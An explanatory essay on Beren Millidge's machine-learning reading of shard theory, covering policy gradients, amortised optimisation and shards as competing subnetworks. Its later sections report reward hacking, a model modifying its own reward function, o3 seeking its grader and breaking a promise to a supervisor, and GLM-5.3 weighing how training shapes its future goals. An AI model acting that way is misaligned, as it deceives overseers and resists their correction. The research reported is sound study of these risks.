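# Beren Millidge's "An ML Interpretation of Shard Theory"

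## Shard theory and the questions Millidge asked of it

"An ML Interpretation of Shard Theory" is a short post in which Beren Millidge, a researcher in machine learning and computational neuroscience, translated shard theory into claims about neural networks. He published it on his blog on 5 December 2022 and, lightly revised, on the forum LessWrong on 3 January 2023. Shard theory is Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of how rewards shape what a person or an artificial agent comes to value. In their account, a learner acquires many separate dispositions, or "shards", rather than one overall goal. Each shard grows out of some kind of past reward and becomes active in situations like the ones where that reward came. Millidge's central claim is that the shards in a trained network would be "loosely-coupled relatively-independent subnetworks which implement specific behaviours" and compete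 to determine what the network does. He offered this as his best guess at what the theory asserts, and as something researchers could check by looking inside trained networks.

### Reinforcement learning

Shard theory takes much of its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard set-up. An agent interacts with an environment, such as a maze, a video game or a conversation. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses its next action using its policy, a function that maps observations to probabilities over actions. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The reward is a number that a learning algorithm uses during training to make the agent's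 recent actions more or less likely. Policy gradient methods, the kind Millidge had in mind, raise the probability of actions in proportion to the reward that followed them.

Murphy states the agent's goal as choosing a policy π that maximises the sum of expected rewards:

V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s is the state of the environment at each step, a is the action, R is the reward for taking that action in that state, and E is an average over all the outcomes that chance and the policy might produce from the starting state s₀. On a quick reading, this seems to describe something that wants reward.

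The same survey also gives equations for how the agent works, which look rather different. The agent picks an action with a = π(z; θ), where z is its internal state and θ its parameters. The algorithm then updates θ using its old value, the action, the state and the reward. Reward is therefore an input to the update but not to the choice of action, unless the designers include it in the observations. After training, developers commonly use the network with θ fixed, and there need not be any reward at that stage.

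Model-free agents act from a learned policy or learned value estimates, while model-based agents predict the results of their actions and use those predictions to plan.

### The baby and the juice pouch

Pope and Turner published "The shard theory of human values" on 4 September 2022, according to *Shard Theory*, LessWrong's index page for the subject. Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Pope and Turner defined a "value" as any contextual influence on decision-making. They acknowledged that this is a broad definition, under which a weakness for donuts counts as a value.

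They built the theory on three assumptions about the brain that they considered fairly mainstream. One is that the cortex starts life with mostly random local wiring, so a person learns most of its circuits from scratch. Genes may settle the large-scale layout, but they cannot encode a circuit that recognises a text message or a juice pouch, because nothing fixes in advance where in the brain that concept will form. Another is that the brain learns by constantly predicting the next sensation or thought and adjusting when the prediction fails. This builds a world model, an internal representation of how things are and what leads to what.

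The remaining assumption is that the brain does reinforcement learning. The brainstem and midbrain contain simple reward circuits, which genes do specify. When one of these circuits fires, the brain strengthens the thoughts and mental routines that led up to it, making them more likely to recur in similar contexts. Researchers call the process of identifying those routines "credit assignment". These contexts are mental, because the outside world affects whether a circuit fires only through the signals the circuit receives from the rest of the brain.

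Readers immediately objected to the assumption about random wiring. Personality traits and even political attitudes are partly heritable, they pointed out, which seems odd if genes cannot specify values. One reply was that genes can adjust how a brain region learns, or how its initial random connections form, without specifying what it will learn. This reconciles heritability with the assumption, but it also means that genes influence values more than a quick reading of the theory suggests.

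Pope and Turner's main illustration is a baby who comes to value juice. They suppose that her genes specify one crude circuit, which produces a reward when her taste buds detect sugar while she is hungry. The circuit contains no information about juice pouches. When she happens to pick up a pouch and sip from it, the circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens the brain activity that came just before. After some repetition, she reflexively moves her arm towards a pouch when it is in the centre of her visual field. Juice behind her cannot yet affect what she does, because she has no representation of anything she cannot see.

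Meanwhile, prediction gives her a rudimentary world model, which now includes a juice pouch that is out of sight. When she happens to turn around, seeing the pouch triggers her old reflex to grab it, and she drinks. This time the reward strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing, and it links the turning to the thought that there is juice behind her. Many such episodes link concepts in her world model to routines that have led to reward.

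The resulting collection of routines is the juice-shard. Pope and Turner define a shard as the contextually activated computations that stem from similar past reinforcement events, and they call a component of one, such as "if there is a pouch in front of me, grab it", a "subshard". Because the reward system responds to many things, many shards develop in parallel, including some centered on people.

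The last stage is planning. Once the baby can predict the results of her movements, reward also strengthens routines that use those predictions, and she acquires a crude planner. Now her shards can conflict. She might turn towards the juice, back towards a friendly adult, and then towards the juice again, and get neither. Pope and Turner expect learning to eliminate this dithering, so that she settles on one plan that reflects several shards. In the process they call "bidding", an active juice-shard raises the probability of plans that end in juice according to her world model, and it may lower the probability of the rest.

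The authors explicitly deny that shards are like little people, although the language of bids makes them sound that way. In their account, shards have no world models or mental workspaces of their own, and most are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one.

### Why the shard aims at juice

For artificial agents, the most important part of the story is what the juice-shard ends up steering towards. Pope and Turner argue that the baby mostly will not come to value the firing of her reward circuit, even though that firing built the shard, because credit assignment can only strengthen computations that took place. The computations that led her to reach for the pouch involved the concept of a juice pouch. None had the form "this will set off my sugar circuit, so do it", so there was no such computation to strengthen.

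They illustrate the point with wireheading, which means stimulating one's own reward circuitry directly, for instance through an electrode. An adult with a good world model can predict that the electrode would produce enormous reward, but also that she would drink less juice afterwards, so her juice-shard counts against the plan.

This argument depends on the learner having the concept of juice, and acting on it, before it has a usable concept of its own reward. Pope and Turner conjecture that human brains learn abstractions in this order, but they allow that some people form shards around pleasant experience itself. The argument would be harder to make for a learner that already represented its reward signal when training began. Pope and Turner also warn that the whole story of the baby is speculation, which they told without hedges for brevity.

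Pope and Turner's case for shard theory rested mostly on its fit with familiar behaviour. People will ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, yet few will give the price of the shoes to save a distant one. Shard theory's explanation is that the rewards that built their concern for children came in face-to-face encounters. People also avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket, which would make little sense if they had one fixed set of preferences. Shard theory explains this by saying that they expect the sight of sweets to activate a shard they would rather leave dormant. Such explanations are easy to invent, and Pope and Turner tried to show that theirs could not explain just anything. For example, it gives no reason for people to become timid around tall sunflowers, and people don't. They also reported an experiment on pigeons whose results seemed to contradict their explanation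 of the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to stick with a course of action because of what one has already invested in it.

### Millidge's two puzzles

According to his CV, Millidge took a doctorate in machine learning and computational neuroscience at Edinburgh and then became a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford. *A warm welcome to Beren*, a notice from MRC BNDU, the neuroscience unit he joined there, described his focus as choice, action selection and inference in the brain. From September 2022 to May 2023 he was Head of Research at Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and both versions of the essay appeared during that time. His team there worked mainly on interpretability, research into what computations a trained network performs.

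Even so, he wrote that shard theory had always seemed to him "slightly esoteric and confusing". In a note at the start of the LessWrong version, he said that he had spent a fair amount of time on the core posts but might still have misunderstood them or missed something crucial, and that he would welcome correction.

Millidge traced his confusion to two sources. He had not seen why an agent that optimises a reward function would not pursue reward, and would instead just repeat behaviours that had earned reward in the past. This confusion is natural for someone who learned the field from the textbook definition of the agent's goal. Turner had argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (July 2022) that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal itself as their main aim. He wrote that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a designer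 rewards a robot for putting trash away, Turner expects training to build routines for recognising trash, seeking it out and disposing of it. By the time Millidge wrote the post, he found this obvious. He credited the change to the idea of amortised optimisation, in which a system learns its responses in advance instead of searching for the best one each time.

The other puzzle was about the shards themselves. Even if a trained agent just repeats what worked, why should its behaviour splinter into distinct, competing pieces? And what would a "coalition" of shards physically be in a neural network, which consists of numbers that get multiplied and added? The baby story offers little help, because "bidding" is a metaphor and Pope and Turner did not say what in a network would correspond to it. Solving the puzzle about reward does not solve this one, because a network could repeat rewarded behaviour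 through a single tangled computation with no separable parts. In his proposal about subnetworks, Millidge tries to explain what would have to be true inside the network for talk of shards to be accurate.

### What the post leaves out

Pope and Turner were writing about human values, and most of their essay discusses babies, altruism and self-control. Millidge left out almost all of this. He restated the part of the theory that applies to trained agents and discussed the brain only in a footnote about the circuits that select actions. Four months later he published a quite different account of what people value, so this post should not be read as his view on that subject.

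*Computational anatomy of human values*, which Millidge published in April 2023, argues that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which people absorb from their culture much as a language model absorbs patterns from text. His account still includes shards, which come from the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. These do model-free reinforcement learning on basic rewards such as food and water, and so build up cached behaviours that need not be consistent with one another. But a person with enough to eat gets few strong rewards of that kind and still has to decide what to do. Millidge suggests that people then fall back on asking what they *should* do, and answer using concepts from their culture. The cortex can also feed those concepts back into the reward system, so that over time people train themselves to find it rewarding to live up to them.

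He thought this explained some strange features of human opinion. If the brain stores concepts as something like points in a space, and learns which are good partly from their neighbours, then hearing two political positions praised together will move them closer together, and approval of one will spread to the other even when they are logically unrelated.

In a footnote to that essay, Millidge called shard theory's emphasis on behavioural shards "highly misguided" and wrote that the important shards govern patterns of thought. The December post had described shards as circuits that favour particular actions. He was reporting what he took Pope and Turner to mean, so the footnote is not quite a retraction, but it does show that he did not think this reading captured what matters most in people. He was no surer of the new account, which he described as almost certainly wrong in many respects.

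Millidge put the disagreement more mildly in a comment listed on the Alignment Forum page *All of beren's Comments + Replies*. He wrote that he broadly agreed with many of shard theory's claims, but that human values came from "a very long process of social construction" shaped by both innate drives and the demands of living in large groups. Turner replied that he did not follow and asked for examples.

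Pope and Turner had set aside cultural learning, imitation and moral reflection for later, so the dispute is over how much those omissions matter. Millidge thinks these topics make up most of the subject. A June 2024 review, *Shard theory: is it true for humans*, drew on psychology and neuroscience and reached a compatible conclusion. It found that the theory's stress on context resembles what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory does not address top-down influences on what people learn to value.

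A reader of Millidge's 2023 essay raised the good objection that evolution must have given people drives beyond food and shelter, such as the pursuit of social status, and that these persist even when someone is well fed. Millidge agreed that such drives matter and that people experience status directly as a reward. If so, much of what he attributed to culture may reach people through the kind of reinforcement Pope and Turner described.

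## Why a trained agent may repeat rewarded behaviour without seeking reward

Millidge's answer to his puzzle about reward depends on a distinction from his companion post, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). Direct optimisation means searching for the best action in each new situation, as a planner does. Amortised optimisation means learning a function in advance that maps situations to actions, so the agent can act without searching. He thought that shard theory describes amortised agents, while much of the older writing on AI risk was about planners.

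### Searching and remembering

In chess, for example, a program that plans by tree search needs only the rules and a lot of computing power. At each move it explores possible continuations and picks the move that leads to the best ones. An amortised player would first have to train on millions of games, but could then choose a move with a single pass through a neural network. It is called "amortised" because training takes a lot of computation but each later decision takes very little, so the average computation per decision, including training, falls as the agent makes more decisions.

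In symbols, let x be a situation, y a possible answer, and L(x, y) a measure of how bad that answer is. A direct optimiser computes

y*(x) = argmin_y L(x, y)

where argmin_y means "the y that makes the following quantity smallest". It repeats this calculation for every new x. An amortised optimiser instead adjusts the parameters θ of a function f, using a dataset D of situations paired with good answers:

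θ* = argmin_θ E_D [ ℓ(y*, f_θ(x)) ]

Here ℓ measures the gap between the function's answer and the good answer, and E_D averages over the dataset. After training, the answer to a new situation x is f_θ*(x). The minimisation happened during training, over parameters rather than actions. Millidge wrote his equations for a problem in statistics, where the "answer" is a probability distribution. A reader found this confusing and suggested a plainer version much like the one above.

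In reinforcement learning, the agent is not given examples of good actions. Policy gradient methods instead estimate, noisily, which change to the parameters would increase reward, without working out the best action. Millidge therefore classed model-free methods as amortised and model-based planning as direct.

Millidge expected planners and amortised agents to also differ in safety. With enough computation, a planner can act in ways quite unlike anything it has done before. An amortised agent's behaviour in an unfamiliar situation depends on how its network generalises from training, and he expected it to stay fairly close to what the agent had done before.

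### Where reward enters

The simplest policy gradient method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. After the agent takes action a in state s and receives reward R, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters as follows:

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇_θ log π(a | s; θ)

The last term is the gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters to raise the probability of action a in state s. The learning rate α sets the basic size of the step, and R scales it. A large reward produces a large step towards repeating the action, a reward of zero produces no step, and a negative reward produces a step away. R does not appear in the trained policy, π(a | s; θ).

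Suppose that an agent has two actions, "grab" and "leave", and that its network consists of one logit for each. A logit is the raw score a network gives an option. Softmax turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

π(grab) = e^z_grab / (e^z_grab + e^z_leave)

Both logits start at 0, so the agent grabs half the time. This time it grabs and earns a reward of 1. The gradient of log π(grab) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the grab logit and −0.5 for the leave logit. With a learning rate of 1, the logits become 0.5 and −0.5, and the chance of grabbing rises to 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. A second rewarded grab would raise the chance to about 0.82.

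If the designers stop training after the first update and reverse the rewards, so that grabbing earns 0 and leaving earns 1, the frozen policy still grabs 73% of the time. The policy consists only of two logits, neither of which refers to reward. A planner that receives the new reward function will leave every time, because it compares the rewards of the two actions when it chooses. If the designers resumed training, the policy would also come to favour leaving, but only after it left by chance and the algorithm reinforced that action.

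The toy policy, however, is too simple to represent reward, while a large network may be able to. The update strengthens whatever computations made the rewarded action more likely. If those included a prediction about reward, the update strengthens that prediction's influence too. So the formula rules out the idea that a reinforcement learning agent seeks reward by definition, but a particular agent may still have learned to seek it.

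Turner's 2022 essay also answered two arguments that training should produce reward-seekers. The first is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward. Turner replied that it selects just as strongly for anything that correlates with reward. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the environment, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care about that above all. The second argument appeals to proofs that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner replied that the conditions of those proofs do not hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

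### What kind of AI the theory assumes

If shard theory describes amortised agents, its relevance to future AI depends on how developers build that AI. In *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, Millidge wrote that the theory implicitly predicts that developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities, entirely or primarily by training a model-free agent on a reward function that covers many different objectives. He thought this "a fairly safe bet". He argued that animal brains work approximately this way and that the brain-inspired AGI DeepMind envisaged would probably resemble them.

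Millidge named two exceptions. The first was a planner like AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI would need unlimited computing power, but a practical version would also optimise directly. Millidge did not expect it to form shards unless its training went wrong and gave it goals its designers had not specified. The second was a program that repeatedly queries a general world model and acts on the results. It gets no meaningful reward and involves no reinforcement learning. Millidge said he did not know what its cognition would be like, or whether anyone could build one.

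Millidge was more cautious in the companion post. He expected a hybrid that is mostly amortised, because learned responses take much less computation than planning, but he stressed that he was highly uncertain. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo combined the two, using a trained network to suggest promising moves and a search to examine them. People also seem to be hybrids. According to the research Millidge summarised, they rely on learned responses when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and plan when it is new and they have the energy.

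Four years later, the bet looks about half right. Developers do train leading language models with policy gradient methods on many kinds of task, but those models first learn from an enormous amount of text without any reward, and many now reason in writing before they act. Millidge had described such reasoning, in a footnote, as a very basic form of direct optimisation. Today's reasoning models fit his hybrid better than they fit the pure model-free agent that he took shard theory to assume.

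Millidge also saw that the two kinds of optimisation might not stay separate. For some problems, the best function for a network to learn might itself carry out a search, so amortised training would produce a planner that nobody designed. Researchers call this a mesa-optimiser. Millidge doubted that a powerful one would fit within a single pass through the networks of 2022, because each pass had a fixed number of steps. He thought one could also form across many passes if the model could write notes to itself.

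### The dispute over AlphaZero

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, thought Turner had generalised from a narrow class of algorithms. His main counterexample was AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero has a neural network that estimates how good a position is, and a search that looks ahead from the current position and uses those estimates where it stops. Branwen argued that the network is only a cache for the search, and that adding a cache to a function does not change what the function computes. If the search runs for long enough, he said, it reaches the ends of games, where it finds real wins and losses that correct the network's errors.

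He supported this by noting that such programs give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, to make victory more certain, and take big risks when they are behind. That makes sense if the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, whatever the margin. A program that had only learned to value things that usually accompany winning, such as capturing pieces, should not play like this.

Turner replied that he would agree if most of AlphaZero's optimisation came from searching on the reward itself, as it does in AIXI. But he thinks most of it comes from the network's learned estimates, and that a system that searches using those estimates may pursue something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning, rather than the reward signal.

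Suppose that engineers finished training AlphaZero and then reversed the reward, as in the grab example, so that a loss counted as a win. Near the end of a game, the search would reach final positions, find the new scores and steer towards losing. In the opening, the search would rarely get that far, so AlphaZero would rely on the network's old estimates and go on playing to win. With unlimited search, it would try to lose from the first move. Branwen is therefore right about a program with unlimited search, and Turner has a point about one with limited search. How far each is right depends on how much search, rather than the network's estimates, determines the program's moves.

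Branwen and Turner also meant different things by "reward". In a game of chess, winning and receiving the reward are the same event, so AlphaZero's willingness to sacrifice pieces can't show which one it is pursuing. Branwen counts a program that plays to win as optimising its reward. Turner wanted to know whether the program would choose the reward signal over victory if it could have only one. AlphaZero's model of the world contains only a board, so it can't represent that choice.

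Another LessWrong user took up the dispute in *when is reward ever the optimization target*, asking for proofs or experiments showing which algorithms treat reward as a goal. Branwen answered that even a model-free method such as REINFORCE can produce a network that has learned to plan, and that this network may plan for reward. He added that a model-based method can equally produce something that does not pursue reward. Millidge makes the same caveat himself when he discusses mesa-optimisers, and it seems to me the most serious problem for his argument, because knowing that training was amortised does not tell us what the trained network computes.

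### Is it just behaviourism?

In another footnote, Millidge joked that shard theorists seemed to be reinventing behaviourism, "except this time programming agents for which it is true". Behaviourists explained what animals do by their history of reward and punishment, and many avoided appealing to what goes on in the mind. In their accounts, as in Millidge's, an animal displays behaviours that reward has conditioned and does not try to maximise reward.

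Turner objected that behaviourism is wrong and differs from shard theory in an important way. He argued that reward reinforces thoughts, and only indirectly reinforces outward behaviour. He imagined someone who touches a hot stove while convinced that they are trying to ride a bike. A simple behaviourist would expect them to avoid stoves in future, but Turner expects them to avoid bikes, because credit assignment works on what was going on in the brain at the time.

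Another reader pointed out that not all behaviourists ignore the mind. Karen Pryor's animal training book *Don't Shoot the Dog* draws heavily on behaviourist research, yet Pryor describes animals working out what the trainer wants. She and her colleagues rewarded two dolphins for doing anything new, and the dolphins began inventing tricks. It is hard to describe this as reinforcing a particular movement.

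For neural networks, the formula supports Turner. The gradient reaches every parameter that affected the action's probability, including those deep inside the network, so two networks that behave identically but compute their actions differently will change in different ways. When a language model reasons in writing, the words of its reasoning are among its actions. If its answer earns reward, the algorithm also makes the reasoning that came before it more likely, including any reasoning about how to get a good score.

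### Reward hacking

Language models often get good scores in ways their developers did not intend, which is known as reward hacking. Branwen took this as proof that they optimise reward. Turner disagreed in a later essay, arguing that "reward hacking" covers two different things. In "specification gaming", a model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. In "reward optimisation", it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the code that calculates it. Turner said that nearly everything researchers had observed was specification gaming, which his 2022 essay was not about. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar distinction, treating the hard-coding of test answers as a rote pattern rather than a sign that a model cares about its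 score.

Turner cited as evidence a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to nudge Claude by stages into modifying its own reward function. By his count, it did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. This fits his prediction but is weak evidence about whether models seek reward, because a model might choose ordinary actions for the reward it expects and never modify the code. Turner acknowledged that nobody had a reliable test for this. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely, imitating what it has read about AI, or pursuing reward as a means to something else.

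Turner has withdrawn one of his original arguments, that an agent would form other motives first because it would not know about reward early in training. A language model has already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it can have thoughts about reward from the start, and training can strengthen them. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, partly for this reason and partly because models may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs seek reward.

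He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. For this prediction to be wrong, a model that could either get the reward or complete the task, but not both, would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself.

### Models that reason about their graders

By 2026, researchers had better evidence about how reinforcement learning affects such thoughts. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined part of the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training. As training went on, the model reasoned more about how its work might be scored or monitored, even in tests that mentioned neither. It also looked for the grader, the automated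 process that scores its output. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase, since in one test the share of responses with this kind of reasoning rose steadily while their length stayed about the same.

Such reasoning need not determine what a model does, as Turner had warned. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a test of this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while the company's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use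 a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it.

A checkpoint of o3 saved towards the end of this phase of training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. In coding tests with a choice of harmless styles, such as single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints also chose the style the grader rewards more often, although the increase was smaller and less certain in some tests.

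This is close to the grab example, except that the researchers changed the model's beliefs about reward instead of the reward itself. They did this without using any reward, by training the model to predict the text of the documents. The frozen policy in the example would have kept behaving as before. The late checkpoint changed its behaviour, as a planner would, even though its developers had trained it with the kind of reinforcement learning Millidge called amortised. His explanation of why trained agents ignore reward therefore does not apply to language models that understand how they are trained.

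This account may still be right about how the tendency arose. Working out what the grader wants and doing it is rewarded in almost every training task, so reinforcement learning could strengthen that routine like any other, producing something like a shard that aims at the grader's approval. The checkpoint also did not meet Turner's standard for reward optimisation, since it broke a promise to complete a task and did not interfere with the grader. Højmark and colleagues use a looser definition, under which a model seeks reward to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide what it does, whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to another goal.

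In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) reported that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, without prompting, that training might reinforce what it does now. It sometimes takes into account what kind of agent it wants to be later. Højmark and Newman guess that this grew out of reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared, but Højmark and Newman warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way.

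In 2022, Turner imagined a benign version of this, in which a trash-collecting robot doesn't press its own reward button because doing so would teach it to care about the button instead of trash.

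## Shards as loosely coupled parts of a network

Millidge also wondered why a network would contain separate shards at all. In *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, he supposed that training tends to build several fairly separate circuits, each producing a behaviour that earned reward in the past. A circuit activates to the extent that the current state resembles the states that led to that reward. The active circuits then compete to shape behaviour through "some kind of normalising nonlinearity such as softmax".

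This was a guess about what training does, and Millidge did not propose a mechanism. The way common networks learn suggests a partial one. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output zero unless their total input is positive. When a ReLU outputs zero, a policy gradient update does not change the weights on its connections. So if two behaviours depend on mostly different neurons, rewarding one will mostly leave the other unchanged. This would help keep separate circuits separate, but it does not explain why they would form separately.

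### An example with three actions

As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that a network controls something like the baby in Pope and Turner's story. It can reach for juice, approach an adult or stay where it is. Each circuit adds to the logits of the actions it favours:

z(a) = Σᵢ gᵢ(s) · vᵢ(a)

Here z(a) is the logit for action a, gᵢ(s) is how strongly state s activates circuit i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and vᵢ(a) is how much that circuit favours the action. When fully active, the juice circuit adds 3 to "juice" and the adult circuit adds 2 to "approach adult". Nothing adds to "stay", so its logit is 0. Softmax then gives the probabilities in the first row below. Each of the other rows changes one thing.

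| | Juice | Approach adult | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both circuits fully active | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Pouch half hidden, so the juice circuit is at half strength | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Juice circuit removed | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Both active, and another circuit adds 1 to "juice" | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

When the pouch is half hidden, the baby's most likely action changes from reaching for juice to approaching the adult, even though neither circuit has changed. Shards are contextual in this sense. In the last row, two circuits favour the same action and their contributions add. Under softmax, raising one action's probability lowers the others', so circuits compete only when they favour different actions.

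The odds of approaching the adult rather than staying are about 7.4 to 1 in every row because they depend only on the difference between those two actions' logits, which the juice circuit does not affect. If the circuits are independent, removing one should not change the relative odds of actions it does not influence.

Turner, who helped develop shard theory, has described artificial agents in terms close to Millidge's circuits and logits. In a comment on Jacy Reese Anthis's *Unpacking "Shard Theory" as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight*, he imagined an agent trained in mazes where the exit is always in the right half and is sometimes red. He thought its policy might contain one component that raises the logits of moves to the right and another that raises the logits of moves towards red things. The agent would go towards red squares when it saw them and otherwise go right.

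### Choosing actions or choosing shards

Softmax could also choose between shards, with the winning shard then choosing the action. Millidge's wording allows this, since he wrote that circuits compete "to be the one to shape behaviour". Machine learning researchers have long distinguished the two arrangements. *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2013) gives formulas for both, which for a choice of actions become:

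Mixture: p(a | s) = Σᵢ wᵢ(s) · pᵢ(a | s)

Product: p(a | s) ∝ Πᵢ pᵢ(a | s)

Each pᵢ is the set of probabilities one "expert" would give the actions by itself. In a mixture, the weights wᵢ sum to one, and each is the chance of following that expert. In a product, the network multiplies the experts' probabilities and rescales the result. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, so the three-action example is a product. *MCP* (2019), a method for combining learned skills, uses a weighted product because a product lets several skills influence an action at once, whereas a mixture activates one at a time.

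The difference matters most when a compromise is available. Suppose the baby can now reach for juice, approach an adult, or ask the adult for juice. The juice circuit gives these actions logits of 3, 0 and 2, and the adult circuit gives them 0, 3 and 2. Adding the logits gives 3, 3 and 4, so the baby asks for juice 58% of the time. If the network instead picks one of the two shards at random and chooses an action using only that shard's logits, the baby asks only 26% of the time, less often than it takes either of the other actions.

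The additive version is closer to what Pope and Turner had in mind, because they expected the baby to settle on plans that reflect several shards. If the network instead chose between shards, and training kept raising one shard's score while leaving another's alone, the network would eventually almost never follow the second. In the additive version, a weak shard can still determine the outcome when the stronger ones score the options equally.

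### Coalitions

Millidge was less sure what a coalition of shards would be. He suggested that the early parts of one shard's circuit might help activate another's, so that the two tend to activate together and perhaps eventually merge. Two circuits can favour the same action without such a link, as the table shows.

In the example, suppose the adult circuit adds only 1 by itself, and a further 1 when the juice circuit is active, perhaps because adults usually bring the juice. With both circuits active, the probabilities are the same as in the first row. But removing the juice circuit now lowers the adult logit to 1, and the odds of approaching the adult rather than staying fall from 7.4:1 to 2.7:1. The two networks behave identically when both circuits are fully active, but differently when the juice circuit is inactive, whether because no juice is in view or because someone has removed the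 circuit.

Other writers on shard theory have used "shard" to mean something more strategic. David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (August 2022) describes a drinker whose other shards form a coalition against an alcohol shard and keep the drinker away from bars, where the alcohol shard would activate and take over. Mutual activation cannot explain this, because avoiding a bar requires some prediction of what would happen there. Millidge's circuits would make the drinker avoid bars only if avoiding them had itself earned reward in similar situations.

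### Two alternatives

Millidge acknowledged that a policy network need not work like this. His shards are in the network's "output space", meaning that each one favours certain actions. A network might instead use most of its computation to process the input. It would compare the current state with past rewarded states, choose an abstract action such as "eat lollipop", and then translate that into muscle movements. The network would then have no separate shards for different behaviours, but it might have "perceptual shards", each producing its own interpretation of the situation.

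Millidge called the other alternative the one-big-circuit view. On this view, the circuits are too tightly coupled to separate meaningfully, and each reward modifies every aspect of the network, slightly changing the probabilities of all the options. He thought this might be correct.

The shard picture is easy to make true if parts are defined loosely enough. *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (2024) shows how to rewrite any ReLU policy network as a tree. Each neuron is either on or off for a given input, so the tree branches once for each neuron, and every branch leads to a smaller policy. A network with d neurons in a single hidden layer splits into 2^(d+1) − 1 sub-policies, so ten neurons give 2,047. Few of these need to correspond to anything that earned reward. Millidge's claim is interesting because it requires the parts to match rewarded behaviours and to work fairly independently.

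Removing parts of a network could help distinguish the three pictures. If there is a behavioural juice-shard, removing it should stop the baby reaching for juice but leave it able to recognise juice, so it could still hand a pouch to someone else. Removing a perceptual shard should change how the network represents the scene, which would affect every behaviour that depends on that representation. If the network is one big circuit, removing any part large enough to matter should disturb many unrelated behaviours, not only reaching for juice.

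*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent designed with such parts. It has separate channels that each predict part of the future reward, and it acts on the sum of their predictions. The researchers trained a two-channel version on Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine shoots sharks, rescues divers and surfaces for oxygen. When they let one channel alone control the agent, the submarine stayed near the surface. With only the other channel in control, the agent played much more aggressively, because that channel mainly predicted the reward for shooting sharks. But the researchers built in the channels and trained them to differ, while Millidge claims that ordinary training produces separate parts on its own.

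A real network could also fall between these pictures. Udell noted that shards in the same network might share the circuits that detect objects, or each have their own. If the juice-shard and the adult-shard shared a face detector, removing it would impair both, even if the rest of each shard was separate. Millidge did not say how loose the coupling has to be for the parts to count as shards.

### Bids for plans

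Pope and Turner's mature shards bid for plans, which Millidge's circuits do not. A simple version of this bidding would score a plan p like this:

score(p) = Σᵢ gᵢ(s) · uᵢ(o(p))

Here o(p) is the outcome the world model predicts for the plan, and uᵢ is how much shard i favours that outcome. Pope and Turner gave no such formula, but it shows how their model differs from Millidge's. Both add up the influence of the active shards, but Millidge's circuits favour actions, while Pope and Turner's shards favour predicted outcomes.

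Suppose a gate stands between the baby and the juice, and the baby has never been rewarded for opening a gate. In Millidge's model, the juice circuit adds nothing to "open the gate" unless the network happens to generalise from a similar situation. With a planner, the baby can predict that opening the gate leads to juice, so the juice-shard supports the whole plan. If the baby then learns that the pouch is empty, the prediction changes and the juice-shard stops supporting the plan, without any further reward.

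A commenter on Millidge's post offered a correction. The commenter understood the theory to say that shards sometimes bid directly for outputs, particularly reflexive ones such as licking a lollipop on sight, and sometimes for control of a "local optimization module", which produces whatever output the competing shards score highest. A shard might also do both. The commenter invited Turner to say if this was wrong.

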